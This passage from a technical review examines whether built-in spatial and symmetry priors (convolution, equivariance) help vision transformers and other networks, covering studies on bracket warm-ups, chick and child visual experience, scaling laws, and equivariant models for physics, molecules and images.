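In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained ViTs on the least visual substitute, sequences of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ) < >, with 64 kinds of bracket. They hid half of the closing brackets, and the model had to fill them in, which requires tracking which brackets are still open. Then they discarded the bracket embeddings and trained the model on images as usual.

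Warming up ViT-B on 3.8 million bracket sequences, 1% of the training budget, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-1k from 77.5% to 79.2%. Mimetic initialisation reached 78.7%, and a warm-up of the same length on pictures of fractals reached 78.1%. A model with the bracket warm-up could also match the ordinary one after processing 28% fewer images. It saw the same 1.3 million photographs fewer times, though, so the result shows a saving in training time rather than in the number of different images needed.

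Controls on CIFAR-100 show what matters in the sequences:

| Warm-up | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5% |
| Nested brackets | 72.0% |
| The same brackets in shuffled order | 67.2% |
| A random string followed by its copy | 66.4% |
| Nested brackets, only the last four layers kept | 71.7% |
| Nested brackets, only the first four layers kept | 68.9% |

The warm-up seems to teach something general about combining information, so it is the best example here of a substitute for data that doesn't work by supplying a spatial prior. It could have taught the model something about the grid, because matching brackets are often adjacent, and neighboring patches in a row are also adjacent in the sequence. But then the first layers, where trained ViTs have their local heads, should have benefited most. Training on string copying also did not help at all, even though copying requires attention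 at a fixed offset, much like a convolutional filter with a single weight.

How much this approach helps under a strong training recipe is unknown. The baseline of 77.5% is more than four points below DeiT-B, and mimetic initialisation lost most of its advantage when the recipe improved. *Procedural Core* (2026) reduces the compute needed by training one small model on such sequences and then expanding its weights in a single step into a ViT of any depth and width.

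### Learning from what a chick sees

Animals learn to see without millions of labelled photographs, and two groups have trained ViTs on visual experience like theirs. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) relied on an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks could distinguish this object from an unfamiliar one, even from 11 new viewpoints.

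The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 small images through the eyes of a simulated chick, for each of four versions of the experiment. At ten images per second, that is a little over two hours. They trained ViTs with learned position embeddings, no labels and no artificial augmentation. The model learned to give an image features similar to those of the next two images and different from those of other images:

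$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s(t,\,t+1)/\tau} + e^{s(t,\,t+2)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(t,\,k)/\tau}} .$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the features of two images and *τ* is a constant. When the simulated chick turns its head, the object shifts across the image, so successive images serve the same purpose as random crops. People still decided that images 0.1 seconds apart should count as alike, but the shifts came from movement through a scene.

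The ViTs recognised the object from new viewpoints as well as the chicks did. Their accuracy rose steadily as the number of training images increased from 1,250 to 80,000. A convolutional network trained the same way did 7.3% better than the ViT, which may reflect its built-in spatial structure.

The comparison with chicks is less exact than it sounds. To test the ViTs, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 11,000 labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. With a classifier that used no labels, the ViT scored above chance. The ViT also made 100 passes over its images, or 8 million presentations, while a chick takes in about 3 million images in a week, based on the researchers' rough estimate of 430,000 a day. Since the test had only two objects, it shows that a ViT can learn to recognise one object from many sides with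 little data, but gives little evidence of how it would perform with a thousand classes.

### Learning from a child's video

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained ViTs without labels on a much richer source, 194 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The video was recorded when the child was between 6 and 30 months old, and at five frames per second it contains about 3.5 million images, many nearly identical. The researchers then froze the ViTs and tested their features on nine tasks, two of which involved outlining objects.

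On average, the best kind of model trained on one child's video performed 70% as well as the same ViT trained on all of ImageNet-1k, also without labels. This matched training on a random tenth of ImageNet-1k, or about 128,000 photographs. An untrained ViT scored 19%. Models trained on two other children's videos did almost as well, so the result did not depend on one home. But the features were more sensitive to backgrounds than those learned from ImageNet, and a separate image generator trained on the same video rendered fine details, such as a dog's legs, poorly.

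Orhan and Lake point out that the recordings cover only a few weeks of waking life, so a model with a child's full experience might do much better. Other differences favour the model. Their training methods used random crops and colour changes, which may have no equivalent in children, and the child had already pointed the camera at interesting things.

A convolutional network with 25 million weights, trained on the same videos, did about as well as ViTs with 85 million or more, while a ViT with 21 million did worse. The ViTs had no built-in information about which patches were neighbours and still learned useful features from one child's surroundings, but they may have needed more weights to do it.

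## Whether built-in structure still helps when data and compute are plentiful

Large vision models now train on billions of images. At that scale, built-in assumptions about spatial structure might still reduce the data or compute needed, make no difference, or hurt performance.

### Three ways a prior could affect scaling

A prior here means any assumption the designer builds in. Researchers usually plot error against training images or compute with both axes logarithmic, because error often follows a power law:

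$$E = a\,n^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log E = \log a - b\,\log n .$$

A power law is a straight line on such a plot, and *b* sets how steeply it falls. Suppose a model without the prior has an error of 64/√*n* percent after *n* million images. A prior could be worth a fixed number of extra images (3 million in the table below), which gives a head start. It could make every image count as four, which reduces the data needed by a constant factor. Or it could be slightly false and add an error of 4% that no amount of data removes, which puts a ceiling on accuracy.

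| Invented error (%) after *n* million images | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior: 64/√*n* | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Head start: 64/√(*n* + 3) | 32 | 24.2 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Constant factor: 32/√*n* | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ceiling: 4 + 28/√*n* | 32 | 18 | 11 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

On a log-log plot, the constant-factor line runs parallel to the line for the model without the prior. The head-start curve begins below that line and gradually merges with it. The ceiling curve also begins below that line, but it flattens and crosses it at 81 million images.

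These patterns are easy to confuse. At 64 million images, the head-start and ceiling models have almost the same error. Even when the prior helps by a constant factor, its advantage shrinks from 32 percentage points to 1. A narrowing gap in percentage points is therefore poor evidence that a prior is becoming less useful.

### Sample savings in theory

Theorists have mostly found savings of the constant-factor kind. The artificial task of Lahoti and colleagues, in which a network must report the sign of a pattern hidden in one of *k* patches of *d* numbers, allows an exact statement for weight sharing. Let the pattern have length 1, and let every number in the image have independent Gaussian noise of variance *σ*². To bring the expected squared error below a fixed small constant, a locally connected network and a convolutional network need

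$$n_{\text{unshared}} = \Omega(\sigma^2 k d), \qquad n_{\text{shared}} = \tilde{O}\big(\sigma^2 (k+d)\big)$$

training images. Ω means "at least this many, up to a constant", and Õ means "at most this many, up to a constant and logarithms". The lower bound covers every training method that, like gradient descent from a random start, has no preferred directions within a patch and no preferred patches. The upper bound comes from a particular two-step version of gradient descent. (One statement of the lower bound in the paper prints *k*²*d*, but the abstract and the proof give *kd*.)

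The factor *k* arises because, without sharing, only the roughly *n*/*k* images whose pattern falls in a given patch train that patch's weights. Finding a direction in *d* dimensions with this much noise takes on the order of *σ*²*d* examples, so *n*/*k* must be at least that large. With sharing, every image trains the same *d* weights. For 196 patches of 768 numbers each, the ratio of the two bounds is about 156, ignoring constants and logarithms.

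A ViT already gets much of this saving, because it applies the same projection and the same MLPs to every patch. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of why fully connected networks need so much data than of any gap between ViTs and convolutional networks.

Photographs also violate its assumption that the noise in different patches is independent. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds that correlations between patches can shrink the advantage of weight sharing, both in how fast training converges and in the final error when labels are noisy. It also recounts a 2021 proof that for kernel methods, a simpler class of learners, building in invariance cuts the number of examples needed by a factor that approaches the number of transformations in the symmetry. Such a saving need not come entirely from symmetry, since *On the Sample Complexity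 of One Hidden Layer Networks* shows that some ways of sharing weights without equivariance give similar guarantees. Locality improves the guarantees further, but a filter confined to a small area cannot also respond to only a narrow range of frequencies.

Locality can also help with computation. Malach (2020) proves in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* that convolutional networks can learn certain local patterns efficiently. Lahoti and colleagues explain the argument that, for fully connected networks, the gradient is too small for a computer with finite precision to follow.

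In one setting, locality changes the slope of the line. Without special structure, the exponent *b* tends to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, an effect called the curse of dimensionality. If *b* were 1/*D* for *D* inputs, halving the error would take 2ᴰ times as many examples, which is 512 for a window of nine pixels but a number with 237 digits for a 28 by 28 image. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks avoid this curse when the function they have to learn is local. The features of such networks hardly change during training, so a fully connected network of that kind could never discover locality, although a transformer can. If the transformer needs extra examples only to make that discovery, and then improves at the same rate as a convolutional network, built-in locality gives the convolutional network only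 a head start.

### Convolutional networks with the compute of large ViTs

The 2020 experiments in which ViTs overtook convolutional networks compared them only with ResNets. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Google DeepMind researchers tested NFNets, a stronger family of convolutional networks designed at about the same time as the ViT. They pre-trained NFNets on JFT-4B, a successor to JFT-300M with about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 classes, using between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. As compute increased, the error on unseen JFT images fell along a straight line on a log-log plot. The best strategy was to increase the model size and the number of passes through the data at the same rate.

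They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared them with published results for ViTs pre-trained on JFT-3B, a similar dataset:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 (estimate) |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 (estimate) |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 (estimate) |

The largest NFNet made eight passes over the data, or roughly 32 billion image presentations, and matched ViTs. This is good evidence that built-in locality and weight sharing do not set a low limit on performance, though they also gave the NFNet no visible advantage.

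The comparison uses a coarse measure and only a few models. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the 0.05-point gap between the NFNet and the largest ViT amounts to 25 images. The researchers also did not train ViTs themselves, so they had no ViT curve of error on unseen JFT images to compare with the NFNet curve and could have missed a difference in slope.

Which network needs fewer core-hours even depends on the chip. NFNets suit the TPU-v4, where the NFNet needs slightly fewer than ViT-g/14. On the older TPU-v3, the same NFNet would need about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently a slip), slightly more than the 210,000 that ViT-g/14 took.

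### ConvNeXt and the 2026 comparisons

The usual convolutional baseline today is ConvNeXt, a 2022 redesign of the ResNet that borrows from transformers. It cuts the image into small patches, applies large 7 by 7 filters to each channel separately, then mixes the channels much as a ViT's MLP does. Hölzl and colleagues chose it because they consider it the only architecture so far that rivals ViTs and is strictly translation equivariant. In practice, its total step size of 32 pixels and the image borders limit this equivariance.

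The largest recent comparison of the two designs uses medical scans. Harsy and colleagues found that their convolutional network was better at outlining organs and tumours, while their ViT was better at classifying scans. They had seen the same pattern in an initial test under equal conditions, where each method had 400 hours on an A100 graphics processor to pre-train on about 630,000 public scans.

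They then tried larger models. Growing the ViT from 205 million to 674 million weights helped it substantially, but growing the convolutional network from 102 million to 696 million did not consistently help, except on two detection datasets with noisy results. They therefore released a small convolutional network and a large ViT. Pre-training on all 2.1 million scans took about 500 GPU-hours for the convolutional network and 12,500 for the ViT.

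The small convolutional network beat the ViT at segmentation with a twenty-fifth of the compute, even though making it larger didn't help. The value of locality may depend on the task, which might explain these results better than a ceiling on convolutional networks. Outlining a tumour requires precise local information, which convolution provides from the start. Classifying a scan requires combining information from the whole volume, and on that task the convolutional network did worse after pre-training to fill in hidden parts than when trained from scratch. Harsy and colleagues did not vary the amount of data and the model size separately at full scale, so their results don't give a scaling curve for either architecture.

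### Rigid bodies: an exact symmetry

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, trained transformers to predict the motion of simulated rigid objects that fall and collide. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles. Each triangle is a token, and an average scene has 5,470 tokens. Given the scene at two moments, the model predicts where the objects will be at the next. If the scene and the direction of gravity rotate together, the correct prediction rotates with them.

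The experiment compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to all rotations, translations and reflections in three dimensions. Both models ignored the order of the tokens, limited half of their attention heads to attending within one object, and forced every object to keep its shape. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding one more prior to a model that already has several.

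With practically unlimited data and budgets *C* from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOPs), the equivariant transformer had the lower error at every budget. The fitted lines are

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}} .$$

According to these formulas, the ordinary model's error is 2.3 times as high at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as high at the largest. If extended, the lines would meet near 10²⁷ FLOPs, far beyond anything tested. But the confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap almost completely, so parallel lines, which are the constant-factor pattern, fit the results about as well.

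Because error falls slowly as compute increases, a factor of two in error corresponds to a much larger factor in compute. The equivariant transformer needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or one twelfth as many, to match what the ordinary transformer achieves with 10¹⁹. However, these are nominal FLOPs, which count arithmetic operations but not how efficiently the hardware performs them. Two models with the same nominal count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in real training time, and the equivariant transformer was one of the inefficient models because it uses many small operations. In the worst case, this inefficiency would cancel nearly all of the twelvefold saving, although better software could recover some of it.

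The best way to use extra compute also differs between the two models. With ten times the compute, the best ordinary transformer is 2.0 times as large and trains on 5.1 times as many tokens, while the best equivariant one is 4.8 times as large and trains on 2.1 times as many. Comparing them at a single size and training length could therefore favour either.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant model's lead over the plain transformer grew as the data shrank. But the plain transformer matched the equivariant model when its training data was augmented with random rotations, shifts and reflections and it trained for thousands of passes. With a single pass over a large dataset, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model stayed ahead. Augmentation can thus replace missing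 data if there is enough compute for many passes, but it does not make each training step more efficient.

### Molecules: a steeper slope

The widening advantage that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found for equivariant models of molecules is a fourth pattern. They compared four kinds of network, trained on up to 34 million molecules. The last column is calculated from the exponents:

| Network | Treatment of rotations | Exponent for compute | Error left after ten times more compute |
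|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Not built in | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Built in, with simple vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Built in, with higher-order features | 0.403 | 40% |

The lines also diverged when they measured cost in hours on identical graphics processors, so slow hardware operations do not cancel this advantage.

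The researchers attribute the steeper slopes to the degree of built-in symmetry, but adding the simplest kind of rotation symmetry raises the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. Most of the increase occurs among three networks that all have the symmetry built in and differ in how richly they describe geometry. eSEN's exponent also improved as the researchers allowed more detailed features. The plain network may also be a weak baseline, since it got worse with more layers while the equivariant ones improved. The researchers left out ordinary transformers because training them was unstable.

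Teaching the symmetry through a penalty based on five rotated copies of each molecule multiplied the compute by six but did not change the exponent for compute. With only 1% of the molecules and 100 passes through them, the plain network overfitted unless it trained on rotated copies. Those copies restored its original exponent, but eSEN's lead kept growing. By contrast, Brehmer and colleagues had found that augmentation closed the gap when data were scarce. The tasks and networks differ too much to identify the cause of this difference, but eSEN has advantages besides symmetry, and rotated copies cannot supply those.

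### Quarter-turns in photographs

Hölzl and colleagues ran the most controlled test on images. Their version of ConvNeXt applies each filter at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so every feature comes in four orientations. The weights that mix the orientations depend only on the angle between them. A quarter-turn of the image therefore turns the feature maps and moves the four orientations round by one place. The final features have 768 numbers, as in the original, in four groups of 192.

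They also tested a pair of transformers. CvT-13, a small vision transformer that contains convolutions, served as the baseline for ReViT-C4, which has quarter-turn symmetry built in. The table lists the datasets from smallest to largest and shows how many points the equivariant network gained over its baseline:

| Dataset | ConvNeXt pair, from scratch | Share of ConvNeXt's errors removed | Transformer pair, from scratch | ConvNeXt pair, after ImageNet-1k pre-training |
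|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 15.22 | 35% | 18.47 | −1.36 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.87 | 39% | 2.60 | −4.10 |
| Office-Home | 11.05 | 24% | 11.85 | −1.27 |
| Caltech-256 | 13.06 | 29% | 21.12 | −2.20 |
| SUN397 | 2.74 | 4% | 13.77 | −4.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.60 | 24% | 9.45 | −7.54 |
| MINC-2500 | 3.42 | 10% | 8.62 | −3.41 |
| Food-101 | 9.54 | 31% | 8.78 | −1.17 |
| PCam | 1.85 | 11% | 0.18 | −0.36 |
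| Average | 10.26 | | 10.54 | −2.84 |

For the ConvNeXt pair trained from scratch on *N* images, the fitted gain in points is 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ *N*. Setting it to zero gives

$$\log_{10} N = \frac{52.74}{9.72} = 5.426, \qquad N \approx 267{,}000 .$$

The fit predicts a gain of 13.9 points with 10,000 images and 4.1 points with 100,000.

With only nine datasets, a single one can change the result substantially. Without the aircraft photographs, the slope falls from 9.72 to 6.23 points per tenfold increase in data, which would put break-even at roughly 550,000 images. Hölzl and colleagues also describe the prior as worth about eleven times more data, but that figure matches the ratio of the break-even size to the geometric mean dataset size (about 23,000 images). It does not measure how many extra images the ordinary network would need to catch up.

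Measuring the equivariant network's advantage in percentage points also exaggerates how much it shrinks with more data. The network made 35% fewer errors than the ordinary network on Oxford Pets, which has 3,300 training images, and 31% fewer on Food-101, which has about 68,000. By this measure, the advantage depends at least as much on which dataset is used as on how large it is.

There is nevertheless some evidence that the ordinary network overtakes the equivariant one when data is plentiful. ImageNet-1k has 1.3 million images, well beyond the break-even point. After training on it, the ordinary ConvNeXt led by 4.45 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with the same classes, while the fitted line predicts a lead of nearly 7. The equivariant network seems to have reached a ceiling, but this may be because it is smaller (8.4 million weights against 50.3 million) rather than because of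 its symmetry. Testing an equivariant network with 50 million weights would show which explanation is right.

CIFAR-100 probably also inflates the equivariant network's average deficit of 2.84 points after pre-training. The network reached 75.67% on that dataset from scratch but only 62.49% after pre-training and a short fine-tuning run, so the fine-tuning settings probably didn't suit it. Without CIFAR-100, the average deficit falls to 2.26 points. The ordinary network is still ahead on every dataset, and pre-training helped it most where equivariance had helped most from scratch. ImageNet pre-training thus seems to provide much of the benefit of built-in symmetry.

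The transformer results support the claim that equivariance helps on small datasets, but it is less clear how fast the benefit fades as data increases. Across nine datasets, the gain fell by 6.33 points per tenfold increase in data, a trend that is not statistically significant. Without the aircraft photographs, the decline is steeper, at 9.90 points, and significant. ReViT-C4 also differs from CvT-13 in more than symmetry. It has 9.5 times fewer weights and a different number of stages, and it restricts attention to windows, which is itself a locality prior, while CvT-13 applies attention to the whole image. Hölzl and colleagues report no pre-trained results for this pair.

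Other recent work on equivariant ViTs offers little evidence about abundant data. Ông and Bökman matched the number of weights, which removes one of the main confounders, but deliberately used few aerial images and describe their gains as preliminary. They also prove that, with a single attention head, their equivariant attention layer can represent every equivariant function that ordinary self-attention can. In that case, the design excludes only functions that break the symmetry, so it adds no permanent error if the symmetry is exact. Fu and colleagues report better accuracy and data efficiency on several tasks, but their position embeddings show how a prior can exclude something useful. Patches that a quarter-turn would exchange must share one embedding, so the embeddings don't distinguish the four corners of an image, even though the top corners of an upright photograph are more likely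 to show sky.

These studies all build in rotation equivariance and leave the handling of translation unchanged, so the break-even figure does not apply to convolution. There are only four quarter-turn rotations, but a pattern can appear in any of 196 patches. If the data saved grows with the number of transformations, as the theory suggests, translation equivariance should save considerably more data than rotation equivariance. No one has measured this by training one modern architecture with and without weight sharing across positions on datasets of increasing size.

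### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because some data obey the symmetry more exactly than others. A colliding block follows the same laws at any angle, so a rotation-equivariant model of it excludes no correct answer, and its advantage can persist at every scale. Photographs are mostly upright, and a flexible model can learn to use that regularity if it has enough of them. Likewise, adding rotated copies to the training data helped the ordinary transformer predict collisions, but adding quarter-turns to ConvNeXt's training images lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points on average. The test photographs were upright, so much of ConvNeXt's training was on orientations that did not appear in the test.

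A prior can be useful for parts of a photograph even when it is false for the whole image. An upright picture of an aircraft has edges in all directions, and an equivariant network can learn one edge filter and use it at four angles. Hölzl and colleagues' classifier could still use the orientation of the features, and it did 4.97 points better than a version that discarded orientation. This may be why equivariance helped on images with an obvious right way up.

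Convolutional networks are not exactly shift equivariant, and among trained models of similar accuracy, they do not clearly differ from ViTs on measures such as local equivariance error. Similar performance by an NFNet and a ViT therefore cannot show how much exact translation equivariance would help.

The studies also hold different resources equal. Suppose a prior lets a model learn as much from one image as it otherwise would from four, but makes each training step take four times as much computation. The model with the prior then performs much better than one without it when both train once on the same images, but only equally well when both have the same computing time and unlimited images. Hölzl and colleagues compared models on the same images. The NFNet study compared models with similar computing time, at a scale where images were not the bottleneck, so its results would hardly have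 shown an advantage in data efficiency alone.

The time a step takes depends on the hardware, and engineering can change it. The quarter-turn ConvNeXt needs 37% fewer arithmetic operations than the original, yet at first it classified 1,089 images per second, compared with the original's 2,321. After Hölzl and colleagues rearranged its computations and tuned the compiler for both networks, it classified 2,411 images per second and the original 2,407. The symmetry no longer slowed the network down, although needing fewer operations gave it no meaningful speed advantage.
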